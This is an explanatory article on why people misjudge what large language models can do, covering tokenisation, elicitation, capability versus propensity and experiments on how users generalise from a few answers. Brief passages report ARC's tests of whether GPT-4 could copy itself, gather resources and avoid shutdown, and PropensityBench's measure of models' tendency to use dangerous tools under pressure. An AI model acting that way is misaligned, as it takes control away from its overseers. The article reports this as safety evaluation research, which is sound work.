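# Why people misjudge what large language models can do, and how that affects judgements of AI risk

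## What does it mean to know what a language model can do?

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. People use them to write code, summarise documents, draft letters and ask about medical symptoms. Most users decide what a model is good for by trying it a few times or hearing how it did on an exam. These methods mislead when applied to language models, although they are reasonable ways to judge a new colleague. The same user may give a model work it will do badly and never think of giving it work it would do well. Such errors also affect judgements of AI risk, because voters, forecasters, companies and governments all base their views of how dangerous AI is on what they think it can do.

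Before we can say that someone is wrong about what a language model can do, we have to say what their claim means. For example, the claim that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, can multiply has at least four readings, some true and some false.

### How developers make a model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a program runs through an enormous body of text and compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more probable. The program is minimizing the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The psychologist Lin (2026) stresses in *Six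 misconceptions about large language models* that this process produces an approximation of how language tends to continue, given what came before, rather than a table of stored replies.

A model at this stage continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers therefore train the same weights further, first on examples of requests with good responses and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Lin warns against picturing this further training as a removable filter over a neutral core, because it changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

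After training, the model's weights stay fixed. A company runs the model inside a harness, which is software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. The company often adds hidden instructions and a search engine. The software produces a reply by picking tokens one at a time from the model's probabilities, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

### Why nobody writes down the abilities in advance

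Developers specify a language model's training objective and the text it is trained on, but not abilities such as translating Welsh or finding a bug in a program. They discover those abilities afterwards, by testing.

Developers can predict a large language model's average prediction error from the errors of smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to smaller models, where C is the computing power used in training, L is the prediction error, and c is the error that would remain however much computing power was used. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve still predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. But that error is an average over a large amount of text, so it does not show which tasks the model will do well.

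OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to an ability, the rate at which GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts held up well except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The company conceded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", citing a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

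Some months before GPT-4's release, the blogger nostalgebraist declined to forecast its specific abilities in *gpt-4 prediction*. He pointed out that performance on some tasks improves smoothly as models grow, while on others it stays at zero and then jumps. More fundamentally, he argued that a list of a model's abilities is ill-defined, because whether the model "has" an ability depends heavily on which task the tester uses as a probe and how the tester phrases it.

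### One multiplication

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 to multiply 6438 by 9038. The reply was 58169844. The correct product is 58186644, so the answer was off by about 0.03 per cent. Its first three digits and last two were right.

That is one observed answer, the kind of evidence most people have, and it supports very little. The model might have answered correctly on another run, and probably would have with smaller numbers. The example was also selected. Ball and colleagues say openly that they printed only wrong replies as examples, but people who share screenshots of a model's blunders or triumphs seldom say that they selected them.

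Measuring average performance takes more work. Ball and colleagues had GPT-4 multiply 500 random pairs of four-digit numbers and found it was right 3.2% of the time, compared with 100% for two-digit pairs. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) reports 6% in a separate run of 100 four-digit products. The two figures are close, but each is an average for one way of asking. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 got 46% of three-digit products right when the numbers were written in digits and 17% when they were written in words with alternating capitals, though the arithmetic was the same.

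Ball and colleagues measured the size of this problem with a second task, counting how often "mango" occurs in a list of fruit. With lists of 15 items, GPT-4 was right 61.2% of the time. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/N), where q is the share of correct answers and N is the number of trials. Here it is about four percentage points either way. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 88.6%. The formula accounts for chance variation in the lists but not for the choice of wording, so the margin can be far too narrow.

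*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition from Harding and Sharadin, under which a system is capable of something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Nobody can observe a model trying, so in practice capability means what a model can do under the best conditions anyone has found. The search for those conditions, through prompts, tools, computing time and further training, is called elicitation.

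For multiplication, the obvious condition to change is whether the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. A model that answers at once has to produce the leading digits first, although they can depend on carries from all the digits to their right. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a far smaller and older model, on 808,000 multiplication problems. It got 2% of five-digit products right when trained to answer immediately and 100% when trained to write out the partial products first.

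One can object that 808,000 worked examples teach a skill instead of uncovering one, and for GPT-2 the objection seems fair. There is no agreed line between the two, so a claim about capability should state how much extra training it allows. Prompting alone did little for GPT-4. *Goat* (2023) reports that adding "Solve it step by step" to large multiplications helped only marginally, because GPT-4 misaligned digits, miscopied numbers and made errors in the partial products. The failure of one method does not show that the next will fail, and a model given a calculator could solve these problems easily, provided it used the calculator.

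Whether GPT-4 would call the calculator is a question about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when nothing forces the choice. Given two large numbers, GPT-4 could have worked in steps, used a tool if it had one, or warned that the answer might be wrong. OpenAI reported instead that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong and tended not to double-check work where a mistake was likely. This habit came partly from training. Before the later stages, the model was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right, but afterwards it was less so. The trials by Ball and colleagues are weaker evidence of propensity than they look, because their prompt ended by asking for "Answer =", which more or less invites an immediate number.

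Researchers have begun to measure such tendencies separately from capabilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. More of a capability is better, but a model can fail a task by having too little or too much of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies this to ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Models at the low end may withhold correct answers, while models at the high end give confident answers that are often false. When a model withholds an answer, a user could easily conclude that it doesn't know the answer.

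### GPT-4 in March 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published exam results, including a score near the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. It also reported that the model invented facts, could take in only a limited amount of text at once and did not learn from experience. It withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. According to the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the release set a pattern for later ones, in which benchmark scores, safety disclosures and admitted limitations appear together.

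The safety tests on GPT-4 show that a published finding may not establish what a model can do. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, to test whether the model could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. ARC found it ineffective at these tasks when using a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. But ARC could not train the model further for the tasks and did not have access to the version that went on sale. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both the further training and the final version.

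A week after the release, Jack Clark (2023) put the point more bluntly in issue 321 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Clark, who had worked at OpenAI before co-founding a rival, Anthropic, wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners "have a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface", and that people would discover it collectively over the coming years. He added that nobody therefore knew the full range of possible misuses either. He used the term "capability overhang" for abilities that a released model already has but nobody has yet discovered.

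Nostalgebraist had drawn the opposite practical conclusion from much the same lack of knowledge. He argued that if people knew how to get the most out of GPT-3, it would be more useful than GPT-4 was going to be. Since they did not, he expected GPT-4 to see little serious use.

A later example of overhang comes from medicine. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a follow-up, the doctor and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Lin says only the workflow had changed. Anyone judging from the first trial how much GPT-4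 could add to a diagnosis would have underestimated it.

People disagree about how large the overhang is today. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one contributor guessed that the overhang has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to draw out the abilities that are easy to reach. But the contributor said messy real-world tasks, where results are hard to check, may be an exception.

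Researchers published the multiplication and counting results above in 2023 and 2024. Models have changed a lot since then, so those results, including GPT-4's arithmetic, are no guide to how well a current model multiplies or counts.

### Two directions of error

People overestimate or underestimate a model on a particular task under particular conditions. They overestimate it when they expect it to succeed more often than it does, and underestimate it when they expect it to succeed less often.

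Suppose a lawyer in 2023 hears that GPT-4 reportedly passed the bar exam, and she asks it to do the multiplication in a schedule of damages. She spots a wrong total, which shows that she overestimated the model. She then decides that it is hopeless with figures and never tries it with a tool that runs code, which would have let it do the sums correctly. She now underestimates the model, although it has not changed and her new belief is right about how it performs without the tool.

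Lin finds the same two mistakes among people who argue about AI for a living. Some dismiss models as mere text predictors and overlook what the models do with tools and feedback. Others see a mind at work and mistake a striking demonstration for a stable skill. The question of whether people overrate AI *in general* therefore has no clear answer until someone specifies which tasks count and how much.

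### Which risks

AI risk here means the likelihood and severity of harm from AI, and three kinds matter most. Misuse is when people use a model to do damage, such as breaking into computers, spreading disinformation or obtaining weapons. Accidents happen when someone relies on incorrect output. Loss of human control would mean that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and people can no longer correct them or switch them off.

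These risks depend on different facts about a model. Misuse depends on how well the model can perform when someone works to get the best from it, because an attacker can retry a hundred times and keep the one output that works. A pharmacist checking a dose asks only once, so what matters is the model's average performance and how readily it expresses uncertainty. Loss of control requires both the ability to act against people's wishes and a tendency to do so. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of what models would do if they had dangerous tools, reports that this tendency is largely independent of general capability. More capable models were not inherently safer under pressure, so an accurate estimate of what a model can do does not measure that part of the risk.

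## How do people infer a model's abilities from a few answers?

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people guess what it can do from the answers they have seen, and use those guesses to decide what work to give it. Someone who sees GPT-4 get a multiplication wrong will probably expect it to get long division wrong too, but will be less sure that it would summarise a contract badly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) called the rule behind these guesses the human generalisation function and tried to measure it in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

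A person starts with a belief b(x|f), between 0 and 1, about how likely model f is to answer question x correctly. After the person sees how the model answered a different question, x′, the belief becomes b(x|x′,f). The human generalisation function gives this updated belief. For example, a person might think a model has a 0.6 chance of solving a physics problem, and lower that to 0.4 after seeing it make a mistake in long division, but leave it at 0.6 after seeing a mistake about Japanese literature.

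### How a better model can give worse results

Every model in a benchmark gets the same questions. Model f's score is Σ p(x)t(x,f(x)), where p(x) is the weight of question x, f(x) is the model's answer, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that correctly answers every question a rival does, and more, cannot score lower. Outside a benchmark, people choose what to ask, so Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share of people's questions to model f that are question x. The score then depends on what people believe about the model as well as on its answers.

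They illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model 1 can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose there are ten questions on each of these three subjects. A user who has worked out that model 1 only does arithmetic gives it the ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The same user decides that model 2 can do mathematics in general and gives it all 30 questions, of which it gets 20 right. Model 2 does at least as well as model 1 on every question, yet it correctly answers only 67% of the questions it is given, compared with 100% for model 1.

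The user is not necessarily worse off, because model 2 also gave ten more right answers. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth −c, model 1 scores 10 and model 2 scores 20 − 10c. Model 2 is worse only when c is greater than 1, meaning a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That is probably the case for a nurse working out doses, but probably not for a student who can look up the solutions afterwards.

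Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible for any such pair of models, provided the better one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. In their proof, people ask the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. Real people don't behave like that, so the proof doesn't establish how often reversals happen, which depends on how people actually generalise.

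### What one answer changes

Vafa and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks. Of these, 57 were from MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and 22 were from BIG-Bench Hard, which is meant to be difficult for language models. The survey produced 18,972 judgements.

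For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change anyone's belief about whether it could answer the other. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, has little effect on whether people think a model can do sums. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and chose most of the later pairs from those. As a result, the data contain many more changes of belief than random pairs would have produced.

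These changes in belief were fairly predictable. Given one question pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT identified the pair that did about 81% of the time. A simpler predictor that used only whether the model's answer had been right managed 60%, and guessing would give 50%. One participant explained that a question was just math, so the model should know the answer. Another assumed that a model would do badly on questions that people could answer by searching online.

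Wrong answers change people's expectations more than right ones do. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict whether seeing the answer to one question would change people's beliefs about another. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change what people expect on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be more likely to. People seem to assume that anyone competent would get the easy question right.

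This reasoning can fail even when two questions look nearly identical. One pair of problems asked which position a player held after several members of a football team had swapped places. People who saw a right answer to the first problem became more confident that the model would solve the second. Meta's Llama-2 70B solved the first but not the second.

### When mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the answers of eight models. For each question they computed yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where b is the belief that the model will be right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They scaled the average so that perfect foresight would score 1. The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter, and it corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 this threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%. These are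 the scores of five of the models:

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 ranked first at the 50% threshold and last at the 99% threshold, where Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, ranked first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. People see a capable model answer well, expect too much of it elsewhere, and rely on it where it fails.

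That may well be right, but the evidence for the reversal is weak. At 99%, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392. They come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and have no standard errors, so the order could be due to chance. GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%. Under a second scoring method, it again came last at 99% but first at 95%.

The beliefs were also calculated from BERT's predictions rather than measured directly in users, and the survey behind those predictions did not name a model. A person who knows that the answers come from GPT-4, or who has used it for a month, may expect something quite different.

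The scores do support the broader conclusion that people are overconfident about all eight models. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the answers that turned out wrong. Saying "50%" to every question would score 0.5, which is better than the estimated beliefs scored with any of the models. On average, those beliefs gave wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, whether the model was GPT-4 or Alpaca.

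People do better when they judge other people. In a smaller survey, Vafa and colleagues used only high-school chemistry and logic problems and told participants that the answers came from either humans or AI systems, without saying which. When participants were confident that an answer would be right, or that it would be wrong, their prediction was correct more often if a human had given the answer. The human answers came from only 15 people, so this result is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that people judge models with a rule that works on humans.

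### Expecting a model to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people may infer a model's abilities by "human projection". They assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for an AI system, and that tasks that are similar for people are also similar for the system.

People start with an "ability model", which resembles the way examiners grade standardised tests. Each test-taker has a single level of ability, θ, and each problem has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 15%. The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem (20% against 2%), but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one (85% against 40%). Failing an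 easy problem is therefore much better evidence of weakness than failing a hard one. Similarly, solving a hard problem is good evidence of strength, while solving an easy one is weak evidence.

People project when they apply this model to an AI system but judge a problem's difficulty at least partly by how hard it is for people. Dreyfuss and Raux write the perceived difficulty as λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A, where δ_H is how hard the problem is for people and δ_A is how hard it is for the AI. The weight λ ranges from 0, where a person judges the AI entirely by its own difficulties, to 1, where they judge it entirely by human ones.

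To test this, they gave 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international maths test for school pupils, to adults and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. They defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the people. Its success did not correlate with human difficulty, and it failed around a fifth of the problems at every level, even those that nearly everybody could do. This may not hold for other models or tasks, but it made the problems a good test of projection, because human difficulty did not help predict how this model would do.

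Participants used human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's performance, even though its actual success rate hardly changed with human difficulty. One group estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each problem, and another estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had. For every ten-point rise in human difficulty, the estimates fell by about 6.5 points for people and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants put ChatGPT's chances at around 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

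People's average estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy on school maths problems was 80%, which was almost exactly right, but they were wrong about which problems it could solve. A survey that asked only how good ChatGPT was at school maths would have missed this error and found people well informed.

The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because participants thought of it as a very good maths student, for whom difficulty matters less, rather than because people project only partly. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, Dreyfuss and Raux found a slope of −0.35, close to the one for ChatGPT.

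After seeing ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem, participants revised their estimate of how it would do on another in the way the ability model predicts. A success raised the estimate more if people found the solved problem hard. Based on the fitted slope, the increase was about 13 points larger for the hardest problems than for the easiest. A failure lowered the estimate less if the problem was hard, but this effect was smaller, about 5 points. Interviewed for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux said people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

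Dreyfuss and Raux allow that projection may be rational. Most users know almost nothing about a model's training, and human performance is at least a familiar place to start. Someone who ignored human performance and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the distortion but might take much longer to find out what the model is good for.

### Why people adopt a model for everything or nothing

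Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the mistake can persist even as people see more results, because projection affects the choice between a person and an AI.

In their next experiment, people solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of each. The best policy is to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. A firm that starts with this policy sees the AI solve 66% of the problems on which people manage 23%. If the firm thinks of ability as a single number, it will conclude that the AI must also be better than people at the easy problems, and hand those over too.

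The AI then solves 66% of the easy problems, fewer than people did. A firm that believed the AI had its own pattern of strengths would now give the easy problems back to people. A firm that projects fully can't divide the work this way, because it looks for the one level of ability that best fits all the results. The AI's large lead on hard problems can outweigh its deficit on easy ones. If that level is above people's, the firm keeps the AI for everything. If it is below, the firm drops the AI altogether and sees no further results that could change its mind.

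Dreyfuss and Raux show that under full projection, using the AI for only one kind of task is never stable, even when it is the best policy. They also show that if the AI improves over time, projection leads people to underrate it at first and overrate it later. People adopt it too late, because its failures on easy tasks count heavily against it, and then use it even for tasks that humans still do better.

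In the experiment, participants chose 60 times between a person and an AI, 30 times for each kind of problem, and after each choice they saw whether their pick had succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. One group saw an AI called Morgan, with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The other group saw a "black box" with no human features. Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that the human-like version would encourage projection.

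In the Morgan group, 55% of people chose the best policy and 34% handed both kinds of problem to the AI. In the black-box group, 73% chose the best policy and 15% handed over both kinds. Given the success rates of people and the AI, the best policy would solve 14.4 of the 20 final problems on average. The AI alone would solve 13.2 and people alone 10.1, so handing everything to the AI was a much smaller mistake than refusing to use it.

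These groups had only 59 and 58 people. An earlier sample, with groups of 150 and 159, also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but no increase in the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged how hard the two sets of problems were for people, so in the second sample they labelled them "grade school" and "high school". This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the first result. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, though the difference in over-adoption remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for this.

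More than half of the participants divided the work correctly even with Morgan. According to the theory, someone who projects fully could not do this, so most participants evidently did not project fully. They could tell from sixty results, with the two kinds of problem clearly marked, that the AI did better on one kind than on the other.

### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

People can project human ideas of similarity onto a model, as well as human ideas of difficulty. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting advice website ParentData.org, matches each question to an answer that people have already checked. When it makes a mistake, it typically gives a sound answer to the wrong question. If someone asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to put the seat, or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

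Dreyfuss and Raux searched Dewey's real conversations for pairs of errors like this. Parents had rated both answers in each pair equally useless, but had rated one a much more reasonable misunderstanding. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. Half saw the reasonable errors and half the unreasonable ones.

Confidence in Dewey fell in both groups, but the fall was 80% larger among participants who saw unreasonable errors than among those who saw reasonable ones. At the end, participants could take a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles. Of those who saw reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey, which is only about 15 people and 6 people.

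Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the gap between their judgements reflects how its errors looked rather than how accurate it was. The experiment doesn't directly show which group judged it more accurately. An absurd answer could mean that a system matches questions badly, which would justify more distrust. Dreyfuss and Raux reply that users rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so its odd mistakes were poor evidence of how good its other answers were.

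Raux suggested in the MIT IDE interview that developers might train models to avoid the mistakes that most damage trust, instead of simply maximising the quality of answers. That would bring a model's errors closer to what people expect. But users would then trust the model more even if its overall accuracy stayed the same.

### Newer experiments

A brief search found no direct replication of either study with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest match, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard tasks do. The researchers planted the errors, so the results show how people react to errors, not what a current model can do.

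The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of boxes to complex ones with a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. This gave participants a reason to bid what they thought the tool was worth.

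Average bids fell as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a small gap that chance could explain (p = 0.161). The results therefore did not support the main hypothesis about difficulty, or the prediction that several errors would make the effect of difficulty stronger.

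Some of the other results point towards projection. Before and after the experiment, participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, and errors on easy tasks lowered these ratings significantly more than errors on hard tasks. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy tasks also bid less than those who saw five on hard tasks. Anthis and colleagues found this second result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

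The researchers suggest that people mind strange errors less when the pattern is easy to see. The diagrams in this study appeared in order of difficulty, or in reverse order, so participants could easily notice where the tool failed. The design may also have hidden some projection, because participants who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. Under the ability model, the failures should lower their opinion of the tool and the successes should raise it, so the two effects could partly cancel out. The researchers also planned the sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could have missed a real effect of a cent or two.

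The result still limits what one can claim about projection. Dreyfuss and Raux found that a task's difficulty affects what people believe about an AI after seeing a single result. This doesn't show that people who have seen ten results and have money at stake will use the AI less because it failed on easy tasks.

Reading a model's explanations of its answers can make people much more confident that they can predict its behaviour, but hardly more accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this with GPT-4, an old model by then. Twenty-eight people predicted its answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

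Researchers can make the same mistake. Some now use language models in place of human participants in behavioural studies, after checking that the model's responses match people's in a few scenarios. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such a match can lead researchers to expect the model to generalise to related tasks as a person would. If the scenario was in the model's training data, the match may be weak evidence of how the model will respond to scenarios that were not. The paper argues this point without measuring it, but it describes the same inference that Vafa and colleagues studied, in which people see a good answer to one question and expect a good answer to the next.

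## Why is human difficulty a poor guide to what a model finds difficult?

Human difficulty is a poor guide because tasks are hard for people and models for different reasons. People struggle with a task because they can hold little in mind at once, or because they never studied it. A model's difficulties depend on the form in which it receives text, how often similar text appeared in its training data, and which of its outputs developers could grade. As a result, the order of difficulty is sometimes the same for people and models, and sometimes very different.

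### Letters and tokens

Many models released up to 2024 could not say how many r's are in "strawberry". Before a model receives the word, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number, which does not indicate how the token is spelled. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens from common letter sequences. "Strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned that these tokens contain one, none and two, and must then add those numbers.

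Working in tokens rather than letters saves a lot of computing. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, point out that GPT-4o needs six predictions to write "The capital of Spain is Madrid", where a model working in letters would need 25. They asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% of them wrong. After further training on other words with the correct counts, it got 0.74% wrong. Its errors on the letter m also fell, from 11.77% to 1.60%, but its errors on the letter a stayed at around 13%. A person who can count r's and m's would almost certainly be able to count a's too.

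Tokens are only part of the explanation. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, had small open models complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier could read information about the letters from the models' internal activity in the early and middle layers. Some of the last layers made the correct answer less likely, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was. The models had to answer at once, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model that can spell the word out first.

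By November 2025 the leading models correctly answered the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows screenshots in which small changes to the question still caused mistakes. Gemini, for example, made a mistake when the question had an extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained models on the original question. The screenshots were selected, so they don't show how common such mistakes were, but they suggest that the original question had become a poor test of spelling.

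### Common and rare patterns

Because training minimises average prediction error, a pattern that occurs a million times shapes the weights far more than one that occurs ten times, even if the logic is the same. *Embers of Autoregression* tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person applying the rule letter by letter would do the same work in both cases. The model's output leans towards probable text, so its accuracy depends partly on how probable the right answer is.

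Rare things are not always harder for models, though. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) reports that models counted rare letters such as z more accurately than common ones such as e, once the text was split in a way that let them count letters. It suggests that common letters carry more linguistic associations, which interfere with counting.

### What developers can grade

Later in training, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the choices behind the highest-scoring attempts more likely. This works well when a program can score the attempts, as with maths problems that have a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. Scoring a business plan or a letter of condolence requires people or another model, which is slower and less reliable. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to improve maths and code most, even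 though many people find both hard.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) make a broader version of this argument, proposing that progress concentrates where training data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. Text records what people wrote, but much less of the mental checking and changes of plan behind it. They use "cognitive dark matter" to mean mental functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as noticing one's own mistakes or switching strategy. They found that the benchmarks published with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 test these functions too little, so developers could easily overlook weaknesses in them.

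In one test, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were asked to build a web application for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, with pieces that the user could drag around the board, but the endgames were often impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The code had loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. A novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces draggable, but would check that the endgames worked.

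Mineault and colleagues give no failure rate for this task, and they expected later models to succeed at it. Their explanation is still a hypothesis. To test it, someone would have to collect the missing data and see whether training a model on it makes the model's abilities less uneven. They suggest the data could include eye-tracking, brain recordings and people thinking aloud.

### Why long tasks go wrong

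If a task has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it completes a ten-step task 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. People also make many mistakes, but they often notice and correct them, while a model that doesn't notice a mistake bases later steps on it.

A model's weights stay fixed during a task, so it can use what it learns along the way only if the harness keeps that information available as text. But more room for text would not solve every problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple business simulation in which every model tested had runs where it fell into a loop of failures and never recovered. These collapses had no clear relationship to how much text the model could take in.

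The effect appears in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a given success rate. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). Mineault and colleagues estimate a ratio of about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. At those ratios, a model that completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time would complete half of tasks that take about five hours, while a person with the same record on one-hour tasks would do so at about 25 hours.

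### Thirty-two models from 2020 to 2023

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested how far the errors of earlier models followed human difficulty. They used ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. The questions covered five areas:

- additions of up to 100 digits
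- anagrams
- the largest city within a given distance of another
- science, from basic to graduate level
- practical jobs such as rearranging an agenda

The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They used a survey of what people expected to find hard to estimate each question's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail it, from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored about 50.

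In almost every case, accuracy fell as questions got harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide to a model's average success. But the researchers also measured difficulty concordance, which is highest when a model answers every question correctly up to some level of difficulty and none correctly beyond it. If a model solves 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, its accuracy follows human difficulty quite well, but a user still can't trust it with the easy ones.

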